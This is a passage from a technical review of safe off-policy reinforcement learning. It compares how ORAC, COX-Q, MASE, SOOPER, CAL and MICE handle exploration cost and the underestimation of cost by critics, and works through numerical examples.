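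With three critics, ORAC was less safe than WCSAC at both risk levels. With eight, ORAC achieved its best result at the stricter level, earning a reward of 12.7 while staying within the cost limit, whereas WCSAC earned 6.7 and exceeded the limit. McCarthy and colleagues chose five critics because both methods did best with that number across the two risk levels combined.

Changing the ensemble size changes how optimistic the agent is, even if $\beta_c$ stays the same, because the standard deviation of a few estimates tends to understate their true spread, more so when there are fewer critics. If the critics' estimates behave like draws from a Gaussian, the formula in step 2 gives on average 56% of the true standard deviation with two critics, 84% with five and 90% with eight. A $\beta_c$ of 1 with eight critics is thus about as optimistic as 1.6 with two. Someone who adds critics should therefore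 tune $\beta_c$ again, and a fair test of ensemble size would tune it at every size.

### Safety during training

McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, doesn't guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a policy that is safe at deployment. Their learning curves show separate evaluations of the policy, so they don't include the cost the agents incurred while collecting data.

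Nothing in the algorithm keeps that cost under the limit. When the optimistic cost is far enough below $d$, the cost weight is zero and the agent ignores cost, even if the true cost is well above $d$. The agent can also move toward higher cost even when it estimates that it is over the limit. For example, if a single actuator has a reward gradient of 4, a cost gradient of 3 and a cost weight of 1, the combined gradient is $4 - 3 = +1$, so the mean moves in the direction that raises cost. The length of the shift doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so even this small difference moves the mean by the full four standard deviations at the start of training.

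The decay of $\delta$ eventually removes this extra risk, but it follows a fixed schedule that does not depend on how much cost the agent is incurring. The shift is also largest when the critics are least accurate. As future work, McCarthy and colleagues propose a method that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its constraints, and confidence bounds that change during training.

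## Keeping the cost of data collection within the limit

Like ORAC, COX-Q shifts the mean of a Gaussian policy, but it uses the estimated cost to set the length of the shift as well as its direction. Li and colleagues call this exploration rule cost-constrained optimistic exploration (COX). ORAC always shifts the mean by the length its schedule sets, but COX can shorten the shift, even to zero, and it lowers the maximum length when recent costs have been too high.

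In each state, COX computes three gradients at the target policy's mean action: $g_r$ for the upper bound on reward, $g_c$ for the lower bound on cost, and $g_m$ for the mean cost estimate $\hat Q_c$. The state counts as safe if $\hat Q_c \le d$ and as unsafe otherwise.

Using the mean here makes COX less optimistic about cost than ORAC. For the action whose cost three critics estimated at 3, 4 and 8, with a limit of 5, ORAC with $\beta_c = 1$ would use a cost of 2.84, which is well below the limit. COX uses the mean, 5, which is already at the limit, so it won't make any shift that raises the mean cost estimate.

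### Choosing the direction

In a safe state COX follows $g_r$ alone, because a limit that isn't binding has no effect on the best choice. In an unsafe state it starts from

$$g_{\text{raw}} = g_r - \lambda\, g_c$$

which is close to ORAC's weighted sum and can likewise point toward higher cost. COX therefore requires that, for a small shift, the reward bound does not fall and the cost bound does not rise. If $g_{\text{raw}}$ breaks either condition, the gradients *conflict*, and COX replaces $g_{\text{raw}}$ with the nearest direction that satisfies both.

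Suppose the policy's covariance is the identity matrix, $g_r = (1, 0)$, $g_c = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The raw direction is $(0.6, -0.3)$. Its effect on cost is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, so cost rises. Subtracting 0.30 times $g_c$ gives $(0.36, -0.48)$. The effect on cost is now $0.288 - 0.288 = 0$, and reward still rises by 0.36 per unit of step size.

For other covariances, write $\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top \Sigma_T\, b$. The rule is then

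$$g^* = \begin{cases} g_{\text{raw}} & \text{if there is no conflict}\\[3pt] g_{\text{raw}} - \dfrac{\langle g_{\text{raw}}, g_c\rangle}{\langle g_c, g_c\rangle}\, g_c & \text{if cost would rise}\\[8pt] g_{\text{raw}} - \dfrac{\langle g_{\text{raw}}, g_r\rangle}{\langle g_r, g_r\rangle}\, g_r & \text{if reward would fall}\end{cases}$$

The covariance matters because the shift moves an actuator further when the policy has a larger standard deviation for it. If the standard deviations in the example were 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 1, the effect of $g_{\text{raw}}$ on cost would be $0.01 \times 0.48 - 0.09 \times 0.18 = -0.0114$, and the same gradients would not conflict.

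The lemma that Li and colleagues prove has a fourth case, in which reward would fall and cost would rise, but this case can't occur. Let $s_{rr} = \langle g_r, g_r\rangle$, $s_{cc} = \langle g_c, g_c\rangle$ and $s_{rc} = \langle g_r, g_c\rangle$. Reward falls only if $s_{rr} < \lambda s_{rc}$, and cost rises only if $\lambda s_{cc} < s_{rc}$. Since $\lambda$ is never negative, the first inequality requires both $\lambda$ and $s_{rc}$ to be positive. Multiplying the two inequalities and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $s_{rr}s_{cc} < s_{rc}^2$, which contradicts the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

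The remaining cases have a simpler form. Substituting $g_{\text{raw}}$ into the case where cost would rise gives

$$g^* = g_r - \frac{s_{rc}}{s_{cc}}\, g_c$$

so $\lambda$ drops out. The projection has the same effect as raising the weight on cost to the smallest value at which cost doesn't rise, which is 0.8 in the example. Similarly, when reward would fall, the projection lowers the weight to $s_{rr}/s_{rc}$, or 1.25 in the example. (The length of $g^*$ differs, but COX sets the length of the shift separately.) With $\lambda = 2$, for instance, the raw direction is $(-0.6, -1.2)$ and the projection is $(0, -1.2)$. A weight of 1.25 gives $(0, -0.75)$, which points the same way.

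So when $s_{rc}$ is positive, COX in effect clips $\lambda$ to the range from $s_{rc}/s_{cc}$ to $s_{rr}/s_{rc}$. When $s_{rc}$ is zero or negative, no value of $\lambda$ causes a conflict. Clipping is also easier to implement correctly than the lemma, because the paper defines $v_c$ with one sign when stating the two conditions and the opposite sign in the lemma.

With a single actuator, the two ends of the range coincide. In the ORAC example with a reward gradient of 4, a cost gradient of 3 and a weight of 1, the mean moved the full length of the shift toward higher cost. In an unsafe state, COX would set the weight to $4/3$, which makes $g^*$ zero and leaves the mean unchanged. An implementation has to check for this case because the formula for the shift divides by the length of $g^*$. When the gradients are almost parallel, the projection leaves a short vector that depends heavily on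 small errors in the critics, and the normalization can still stretch it to the full length of the shift.

The projection also protects safety less than its purpose suggests, because in a state that is already over the limit, it only keeps the lower bound on cost from rising. The mean estimate can still rise along the same direction, so the step length has to limit that increase.

### Choosing the length

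Let $r = d - \hat Q_c$ be the room left under the limit, and let $s = \langle g_m, g^*\rangle$ be the rate at which the mean cost estimate changes along the chosen direction. COX shifts the mean by $\eta^*\,\Sigma_T\, g^*$, where

$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if the mean cost falls } (s<0)\\ 0 & \text{if it rises and the state is unsafe } (r<0)\\ \min(r/s,\ \eta) & \text{if it rises and the state is safe } (r\ge 0)\end{cases}$$

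and $\eta = \sqrt{2\delta}/\|g^*\|_\Sigma$ is the longest step that the trust region allows.

In this example, the cost limit is 2.5, roughly equivalent to 25 per 1,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The mean cost is 2 and rises by 0.8 per unit along a reward gradient of length 1. With the identity covariance, a full step of 6 would raise the predicted cost to $2 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8$. COX shortens the step to $(2.5 - 2)/0.8 = 0.625$, which brings the predicted cost to exactly 2.5. The table shows how the step depends on the mean cost and its slope.

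| Mean cost | Slope along $g^*$ | Step | Predicted cost after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |

In the last row, COX falls back on the target policy, whose predicted cost is above the limit. The rule can keep exploration from raising the predicted cost, but only training can lower the target policy's own cost.

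Li and colleagues list a maximum step length of 6 among their settings. This most naturally means $\sqrt{2\delta} = 6$, a shift of six standard deviations, because $\eta$ changes with the gradient. However, their pseudo-code labels the same setting $\delta$, and $\delta = 6$ would give a shift of only about 3.5 standard deviations.

Real policies are usually narrower than the one in this example. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of six standard deviations is 0.6, which adds 0.48 to the cost and stays within the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the full shift would be 1.2, and COX cuts it to 0.625. The cap therefore reduces the shift most when the policy is wide, which is typically early in training.

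The lemma also sets the step to zero whenever $s = 0$. This is right in an unsafe state but not in a safe one, where every length is equally good according to the proof. For example, if the critics predict no cost for any action in an empty room, $s$ is zero, and the printed rule would stop the robot from exploring the safest part of its environment. An implementation should take the full step when the state is safe and $s = 0$.

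In unsafe states the step is either full or zero, and after the projection a small difference between gradients can decide which. In the direction example, the projected direction leaves the lower bound on cost unchanged. If the mean cost has the same gradient as the lower bound, then $s = 0$ and COX doesn't move. If both estimates average the same quantiles, the two gradients differ only where the critics' disagreement varies with the action. With a mean cost gradient of $(0.8, 0.7)$, $s = 0.36 \times 0.8 - 0.48 \times 0.7 = -0.048$ and COX takes the full step. With $(0.8, 0.5)$, $s$ is $+0.048$ and the step is zero.

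The disagreement falls along $g^*$ in the first case and rises in the second. So after a projection that stops cost from rising, COX explores only where the critics agree more about cost, which is the opposite of optimism in the face of uncertainty. That may be sensible when the cost is over the limit, but Li and colleagues don't discuss it.

### Two versions of the rule for safe states

In safe states, COX follows $g_r$ according to the paper's text, but $g_r - \lambda g_c$ without the projection according to the pseudo-code.

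With the same gradients, $\lambda = 0.5$, a mean cost of 2 and a limit of 2.5, the text's version shifts the mean by $(0.625, 0)$. In the pseudo-code's version, the slope is 0.30, so $\eta^*$ is $0.5/0.30 \approx 1.67$ and the shift is $(1.0, -0.5)$. Both bring the predicted cost to 2.5, but the predicted reward rises by 0.625 in the first version and by 1.0 in the second. Following reward alone gains less reward here because the predicted cost reaches the limit sooner.

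The argument for ignoring cost in a safe state holds at the target policy's mean, where the limit isn't binding, but not once the shift is long enough to reach the limit. Choosing direction and length together would do better than either version. Within a distance of 6, a shift of about $(3.99, -4.48)$ also has a predicted cost of 2.5, and its predicted reward is higher by 3.99. But this approach would depend on the gradients being accurate much further from the mean.

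Anyone reproducing COX-Q should check the code that Li and colleagues published to see which of the two directions it uses and how it selects the action. The pseudo-code selects the action by adding noise to an action mean, $\mu_e$, that the paper doesn't define. The mean of the noise is the shift, so if $\mu_e$ already includes the shift, the agent moves twice as far as intended, and the predicted cost in the step-length example becomes 3 instead of 2.5.

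### Adjusting the maximum step to recent costs

Near a good policy, $g^*$ becomes small and the sign of $s$ keeps changing. The step then switches on and off from one state to the next, which Li and colleagues describe as pure extra noise in the actions. They therefore also adjust $\delta$, and with it the maximum step, based on the average cost $\bar c$ of recent transitions in the replay buffer. These transitions come from policies close to the current one, so $\bar c$ is a fair measure of the current cost of exploration.

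The formula in the paper is

$$\min_{0<\delta\le\bar\delta}\; \delta\,(d - \bar c)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the largest value allowed. Minimizing this lowers $\delta$ when the agent is under the limit and raises it when the agent is over, which is the opposite of the behavior that Li and colleagues describe. A corrected update would be

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\delta + k\,(d_{\text{step}} - \bar c),\; 0,\; \bar\delta\right)$$

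with $k$ the learning rate and $d_{\text{step}}$ the limit per step.

The limit also has to be in the same units as $\bar c$. In the navigation tasks, a limit of 10 over 400 steps allows an average of 0.025 per step, while the discounted limit $d$ is about 1. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the average cost per step can never exceed 1, so an implementation that compares $\bar c$ with the discounted limit would never reduce $\delta$.

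Even with the right sign and units, the adjustment can be very slow. Li and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0001. Suppose the recent cost is 0.05 per step, twice what is allowed. A plain gradient update then lowers $\delta$ by 0.0000025, so bringing $\delta$ from 18 (a shift of six standard deviations) to zero would take 7.2 million updates. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, could do it in about 180,000.

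The adjustment responds only after harm has happened, whether or not exploration caused it. If the target policy itself exceeds the limit, $\delta$ shrinks to zero but the costs continue. Li and colleagues switched the adjustment off in their driving tests, where the limit was only 0.01 per episode, because it would have ended optimistic exploration.

### How well COX bounds the cost

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, claims "controlled data collection cost" in its abstract. (The preprint has a slightly different title.) "Controlled" is a better word than "bounded" here, because the lemmas don't limit the total cost of exploration even if the critics are perfect.

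This happens because COX checks one action at a time. The cost critic estimates the discounted cost of taking an action and then following the target policy, but at the next step the agent explores again. Suppose the target policy costs 0.02 per step, so its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 2, and every state has a promising action that costs an extra 0.2. The estimate for that action is $0.22 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.2$, which is within the limit of 2.5. COX therefore permits it in this state and, for the same reason, in every later state. The explorer then incurs a cost of 0.22 at every step, for a discounted cost of 22, almost nine times the limit.

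This example is deliberately a bad case. If the tempting action led to more dangerous states, the critics' cost estimates there would be higher and COX would shorten its steps. But COX doesn't track the cost the agent has already incurred, so it can use the same room under the limit repeatedly. Only the slow adjustment of $\delta$ responds to the total cost.

The predicted cost of a single step can also be wrong, because it assumes that cost changes linearly from the target policy's mean. If the true cost along the direction is $2 + 0.8x + 2x^2$, a step of 0.625 gives a cost of 3.28, not the predicted 2.5. Clipping actions to their allowed range can undo the projection. If the target mean is $(0, -0.9)$ and the shift is $(0.36, -0.48)$, the second coordinate stops at −1. The actual shift is then $(0.36, -0.10)$, and cost rises by 0.228 instead of staying level.

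The step length depends on the mean cost, not the tail. An action that costs 1 in 95% of cases and 29 in 5% has a mean of 2.4, so COX accepts it under a limit of 2.5, although its CVaR at 0.05 is 29. The lower bound $g_c$ is based on the upper quantiles, but it affects only the direction of the shift.

Li and colleagues' derivation of COX assumes accurate value estimates, especially for cost. They write that COX doesn't effectively control the cost of data collection when the critics are unreliable, as they often are early in training. Wu and colleagues showed that off-policy methods significantly underestimate cost, so the errors tend to make exploration more dangerous. If the critics estimate a cost of 2 where the true cost is 4, COX treats an unsafe state as safe and follows reward alone. If they underestimate the slope tenfold, COX allows a step up to ten times as long. Li and colleagues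 suggest combining COX with a learned model of the environment or with reachability analysis, which works out from which states the agent can still avoid danger.

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with COX-Q, works on the critics instead of exploration. It estimates reward and safety jointly, using the correlation between the critics' errors in the two. In one task, the safety signal was 1 while a walking robot stayed upright and 0 when it fell. Falls were rare, so the critics' safety estimates hardly differed and the correlations became unstable. Li, Zanger and colleagues added the robot's forward speed to the signal, which makes the estimates more varied but also scores a faster robot as safer. In COX, the same lack of disagreement between the critics would make $g_c$ equal to $g_m$, so the agent would often stand still after a projection.

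### Blocking or replacing unsafe actions

COX adjusts the distribution from which the agent draws its actions, but it doesn't check each action drawn. Other methods check every action and reject some. The conservative safety critic, for example, resamples dangerous actions.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MASE, which can be combined with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step it permits only actions for which

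$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated cost of the step, $\Gamma$ is its uncertainty and $b$ is the current threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an action with an estimate of 0.3 ± 0.15 passes. One with an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.4 doesn't, although its expected cost is lower.

If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to the starting state. MASE then penalizes the action that led to the stop by a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 when that uncertainty is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05, so stops that were probably unnecessary are penalized less. As the estimates improve, MASE rewrites the penalties in the replay buffer.

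Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on grid worlds and Safety Gym and report no violations, even during training. The safety guarantee requires that, with high probability, the uncertainty interval contain the true cost for every state and action, and that the best policy stay below the threshold by some margin. It also requires an emergency stop that works from any state. A simulator can provide one, but a fast-moving car can't just return to where it started. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops can be expensive when a person has to intervene, and suggest future work in which the agent learns to return by itself.

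MASE also solves a different problem from COX-Q. It is meant to prevent every violation and does not cover limits on expected total cost or CVaR. It can handle a strict limit on each episode's total cost by setting the threshold to the limit minus the cost so far. For example, if each step costs at most 1 and the limit is 10, without discounting, MASE allows every action until the total exceeds 9. Once the total reaches 10, it allows only actions that are certain to have zero cost, and it ends the episode if there are none.

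A method from January 2026 replaces the emergency stop with a second policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that MASE's stop can in effect halt time in any state. Their algorithm, SOOPER, instead hands control to a cautious policy that the designer has trained beforehand, from stored data or in a simulator. Before each action $a_t$ it checks whether

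$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q_c^{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost the agent has already incurred in this episode. $Q_c^{\text{safe}}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the cautious policy. If their total reaches the limit, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

In the earlier example of the tempting action, suppose the cautious policy costs 0.02 per step and the forecasts are exact. The total is 2.20 before the first use of the action and 2.40 before the second, so SOOPER allows both. An immediate third use would bring the total to 2.59, above the limit of 2.5, so the cautious policy takes over for dozens of steps, until discounting has made the action's extra cost small enough. The discounted cost of the episode stays below 2.5, whereas COX's check on single actions allowed a cost of 22.

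SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside a learned model of the environment. Each simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from then on. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more reward without them. Wendl and colleagues report better safety and performance than other safe exploration methods in simulated benchmarks, and also ran SOOPER on a physical robot.

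It can be proved that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty intervals contain the true dynamics and that the cost function changes no faster than a known rate. Safety Gym violates the second assumption because the cost jumps at the edge of a hazard.

The pessimistic forecast may also be too strict to use as the theory prescribes. It adds a penalty to each step's cost, proportional to the model's uncertainty. The penalty's coefficient includes the factors $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $1+\sqrt{n}$ for a state with $n$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 16 dimensions, these multiply to 495. If the remaining constants multiply to about 1, an uncertainty of 0.005 in a single step adds about 2.5 to the forecast, which uses up the whole limit.

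McCarthy and colleagues chose not to block actions in ORAC. Their objections to methods that do include this kind of excessive caution and the knowledge these methods require in advance. For SOOPER, that knowledge is mainly the cautious policy, which has to meet the limit in every environment the designer considers plausible. If the designer trained it in a simulator without moving obstacles and the real room has them, control passes to a policy that wasn't trained to avoid them.

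## Training the critics and the policy on the collected data

ORAC and COX-Q start each exploratory step from the target policy and use cost critics to decide where to go from there. If the critics underestimate cost, the target policy itself breaks the limit, and exploration adds further risk. An optimistic mistake during data collection at least produces a transition with the true cost, whereas one during training changes the policy, which may then repeat the harmful action in every later episode. The learner therefore has to be more cautious than the explorer, and it needs protection against underestimating cost, which off-policy training tends to cause.

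### How the cost estimate sinks

Wu and colleagues trace the error to minimization. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 3, and each estimate is independently 2 or 4 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. But if the actor picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 2 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 2.5 even though the action always costs 3.

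The cost critic's training target is $c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where the actor chooses $a'$. Because the actor favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, the low estimates enter the target. This repeats at each earlier step, and the errors add up. If each choice lowers the estimate by only 0.01, the total error at $\gamma = 0.99$ approaches $0.99 \times 0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 0.99$.

Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, equivalent to about 25 per 1,000 steps, and a policy has a true cost of 3, but the critics predict 2.01. Because the predicted cost is below the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls when it should rise. At ORAC's learning rate of 0.0005, plain gradient updates would take $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 in about 4,100 updates if nothing else changed. In practice, the actor shifts toward reward as $\lambda$ falls, and the predicted cost rises until it reaches 2.5. If the error stays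 the same, training settles at a true cost of 3.49, or about 35 per episode, which is 40% over the limit.

Errors in cost estimates can matter more than errors in reward estimates. Subtracting 1 from every reward estimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but subtracting 1 from every cost estimate can make a policy that violates the limit appear to satisfy it. For a fixed policy, the best $\lambda$ is zero if the predicted cost is below the limit and infinite if it is above. If the limit is 2.5, a change in predicted cost from 2.49 to 2.51 therefore moves the best $\lambda$ from zero to infinity. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this jump occurs even with exact cost estimates, because the objective is linear in $\lambda$. It adds a quadratic term so that the best $\lambda$ changes continuously with cost.

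Wu and colleagues argue that replayed data make the problem worse because they come from other policies, and critics are less accurate for actions those policies rarely took. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also found underestimated costs in two on-policy methods, so replay isn't the only source.

Without a floor, the cost critic's estimate can fall far below any possible value. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a critic that fell to about −800 on a task where the discounted cost must lie between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. The algorithm adjusted $\lambda$ from measured episode costs, so the critic's fall did not directly lower $\lambda$, and the actor could keep optimizing for impossible negative costs. Keeping the critic at or above zero fixed this,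 and is an easy safeguard for any task in which costs can't be negative.

### CAL's upper bound and quadratic penalty

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian) updates the actor and $\lambda$ using an upper confidence bound on cost, which is the mean of four to six cost critics' estimates plus $k$ standard deviations. All but one task use $k = 0.5$. With this setting, for example, estimates of 3, 4 and 8 give a bound of 6.08. If the cost limit is 5, $\lambda$ then rises, whereas using the mean of 5 would leave it unchanged.

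Each critic still trains toward its own ordinary target. CAL therefore leaves the underestimate in the critics and adds a margin afterward, which helps only if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. On PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs, the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the same kind of bound in offline learning, and acknowledges that the bound leaves fewer policies to choose from. Caution also creates a practical problem in CAL, because the margin fluctuates with the critics' disagreement and the policy therefore keeps crossing the apparent limit in both directions.

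CAL's augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty, $\frac{c}{2}(Q_c - d)^2$, which is meant to damp that movement. With $d = 2.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 10$, the effective weight on cost is 0.5 when the upper bound is 2.45, 1 at the limit, 2 at 2.6 and 6 at 3.0. An ordinary Lagrangian would keep the weight at 1 in all four cases and need many updates of $\lambda$ to change it. When the average upper bound over a batch is at or below $d - \lambda/c$, CAL drops both penalties and the actor maximizes reward alone. Otherwise the squared term, which also grows as the cost falls below the limit, would penalize a policy with a cost of 1 for being so far below it.

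Wu and colleagues model training as a smooth process in continuous time and prove that, for large enough $c$, the combined rate of change of the policy and $\lambda$ decreases near a locally optimal policy. In their experiments, $c = 0$ led to severe oscillations, and a very large $c$ slowed the growth of reward. They set $c$ to 10 on most tasks, but to 100 for the ant and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so it needs tuning.

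The CAL paper predicts that the method's two parts will help each other. A steadier policy should collect data in a smaller region, where the critics come to agree and the safety margin shrinks. This is consistent with the paper's measurements on two tasks, in which the disagreement decayed and the upper bound approached the true cost.

CAL, published in 2024, learned faster than three other off-policy methods on Safety Gym and on simulated walking robots with speed limits. It reached about the same reward as the best on-policy methods in far fewer steps. Setting $k = 0$ caused many more violations, and on two button tasks the policy never learned to satisfy the safety limit.

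Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where each bidding policy had to run unchanged for a week. The reward was the advertisers' payments, which in the fourth week were 226 in normalized units with CAL and 96 with the best alternative. The constraint was to meet the advertisers' target returns. CAL violated it 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for that alternative.

### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

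COX-Q can correct the critics' targets directly with *truncated quantile critics*, which drop the highest pooled quantiles for reward and the lowest for cost before building the targets. For example, if the pooled cost quantiles are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, dropping the lowest two raises their mean from 3 to 4.

Li and colleagues used five critics and these settings:

| Tasks | Quantiles in the pool | Reward quantiles dropped | Cost quantiles dropped |
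|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with a speed limit | 125 | 2 | 5 |
| Navigation | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | 125 | 1 | 0 |

The paper's wording suggests that these numbers are totals, so dropping 5 removes 4% of the pool. If the code instead drops 5 per critic, it removes 20%, a much stronger correction. The code is therefore worth checking before copying the settings.

Because truncation changes the targets, its effect accumulates just as the original error does. Raising each next estimate by 0.01 eventually raises the prediction by about 1. The two effects are not guaranteed to cancel. Truncation also raises the estimate wherever outcomes are random, even if the critics are exactly right, and this increase doesn't disappear with more data.

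Truncation is also a problem when rewards are sparse. If only 2 of 125 reward quantiles include a goal bonus of 30, they contribute 0.48 to the mean, and dropping them removes the bonus from the estimate entirely. Li and colleagues found that heavy truncation can suppress learning on navigation tasks, so they turned it off there. They instead updated the actor and $\lambda$ with an upper estimate of cost based on CVaR, as in WCSAC, and kept CAL's augmented Lagrangian with $c = 10$. COX-Q therefore drops the lowest cost quantiles only in the walking tasks, and its benefits elsewhere must come from other parts of the method.

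ORAC's learner is less protected against critic error because it trains on the CVaR estimate without an upper bound across critics. CVaR guards against unlucky outcomes in the environment, but if every quantile estimate is 1 too low, the CVaR estimate is also 1 too low. Li and colleagues describe ORAC as also using the augmented Lagrangian, while McCarthy and colleagues specify standard WCSAC updates, so reproductions of ORAC may differ in how they train the actor.

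### Remembering where harm occurred

MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), from Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates only near places where the agent has recently incurred cost. It stores those states in a memory, compressed by a random projection $f$, and gives each new state $s$ an extra cost

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s)-f(s_i)\rVert^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

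where the sum runs over the ten nearest stored states. If all ten are identical to $s$, the extra cost is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. MICE normalizes these values and trains the critic toward $c + \beta c^I + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$. (This $\beta$ is a weight on remembered cost, unrelated to the confidence bounds.)

After each update, MICE compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost measured on the current policy's trajectories, then raises the weight $\beta$ if the prediction was too low and lowers it if it was too high. The rule also multiplies the result by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the extra cost shrinks toward zero even if the critic still underestimates. The convergence proof relies on this decay.

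An ablation suggests that it matters where the extra cost is added. When Gao and colleagues replaced the remembered cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15, the policies performed worse. The constant 5 led to more violations than 3, so simply raising every estimate does not reliably reduce violations.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE only with on-policy methods. Li and colleagues consider it adaptable to replayed data, but an optimistic exploration policy would complicate the correction of $\beta$. Trajectories from that policy measure the cost of exploring, while the critic predicts the cost of following the target policy. An implementation would need separate runs of the target policy or a way to adjust for the difference. The memory also can't be used to identify a hazard the agent has never encountered.

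In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) use measured cost to shift the threshold for judging an action safe. If the critics predict an average cost of 2 and recent episodes cost 3, the method adds 1 to each prediction before comparing it with the limit. With a limit of 2.5, an action with a predicted cost of 1.8 counts as 2.8 and is judged unsafe. They call this a heuristic because the predictions come from replayed states, while the measured costs come from whole episodes.

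For actions that look unsafe, the method samples small changes to the action, finds a nearby one with a lower predicted cost and pulls the actor toward it. A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull. Unlike $\lambda$, it never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the cost limit again. On a walking task with a cost limit of 25, adding this guidance to a version of Soft Actor-Critic that uses a multiplier reduced the cost from 26.4 to 1.5 and tripled the reward. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the correction for measured cost. The update of $\lambda$ uses the uncorrected critic, so an underestimate of the cost can still lower $\lambda$.

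### A lower bound for exploring, an upper bound for learning

COX-Q explores with a lower bound on cost and trains with an upper one, which seems contradictory. Under a limit of 5, an action with cost estimates of 3, 4 and 8 is then attractive to try during exploration but too dangerous for the trained policy to adopt.

Using both bounds makes sense if trying an action brings the critics' estimates of its cost closer together. If the true cost is 3, the recorded costs pull all three estimates, and therefore both bounds, toward 3, and the target policy can adopt the action. If the true cost is 8, both bounds rise or stay high, and the explorer also stops favoring the action. This requires the critics to train on recorded costs. Using the lower bound in their training targets would add to the underestimation.

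Optimism can help correct the critic's underestimation of cost, because using a lower bound on cost draws the explorer toward actions whose predicted cost is too low. Each correction adds to the cost incurred during training.

The bounds can also conflict, because the explorer starts from the target policy, which the upper bound pushes away from doubtful actions. Suppose such an action is at 0.6 and the upper bound has pushed the target policy to 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. ORAC's initial shift of four standard deviations reaches only 0.4, and the shift shrinks during training, so the explorer will almost never try the action.

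The learner and the explorer also share $\lambda$. In ORAC's exploration rule, an optimistic cost estimate 2.16 below the limit gives a cost weight of zero when $\lambda$ is 1, but 1.84 when $\lambda$ is 4. When a cautious learner raises $\lambda$, it therefore makes the explorer more cautious too. Underestimating the cost lowers $\lambda$, which weakens the penalty in both training and exploration.

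Finally, exploration changes the average predicted cost in a batch. If 80% of a batch comes from ordinary states with a predicted cost of 2, and 20% from risky states that only the explorer visits, with a predicted cost of 8, the average is 3.2. Under a limit of 2.5, $\lambda$ then rises, even though the target policy would meet the limit in the states it normally visits. Correcting the distribution of the data would address this but would require estimating more quantities. CAL's explanation of how its margin shrinks also assumes data concentrated near the current policy, which an explorer that strays far from that policy does not provide.

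### Update ratio, sparse costs and replay

Wu and colleagues trained CAL with 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah. With batches of 256, the learner draws each transition about 5,120 times on average at 20 updates per step, compared with 256 times at one update per step. When they tried 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on two tasks, more updates improved the other methods' rewards but not their compliance with the limit, so extra training alone did not fix the cost error.

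Li and colleagues chose a ratio of 1 for both CAL and COX-Q because more updates quickly made policies too cautious on their tasks. They attribute this to sparse costs of 0 or 1, whereas CAL's original walking tasks used the robot's speed as a cost at every step. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because CAL also used a ratio of 20 on Safety Gym tasks with sparse costs. A practitioner should probably start at 1 and raise the ratio only while predicted and measured costs stay close. If the algorithm updates $\lambda$ at every training step, a higher ratio also makes $\lambda$ change faster per environment step, so $\lambda$ may need a lower learning rate.

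When costs are sparse, many batches contain nothing to learn from. If one transition in a thousand has a cost, 77% of batches of 256 contain no cost. Li and colleagues suggest two remedies, prioritized replay and hindsight experience replay, but test neither. Prioritized replay draws some transitions more often, typically those the critic predicts badly. Hindsight experience replay relabels old attempts as if the agent had been aiming for what it reached.

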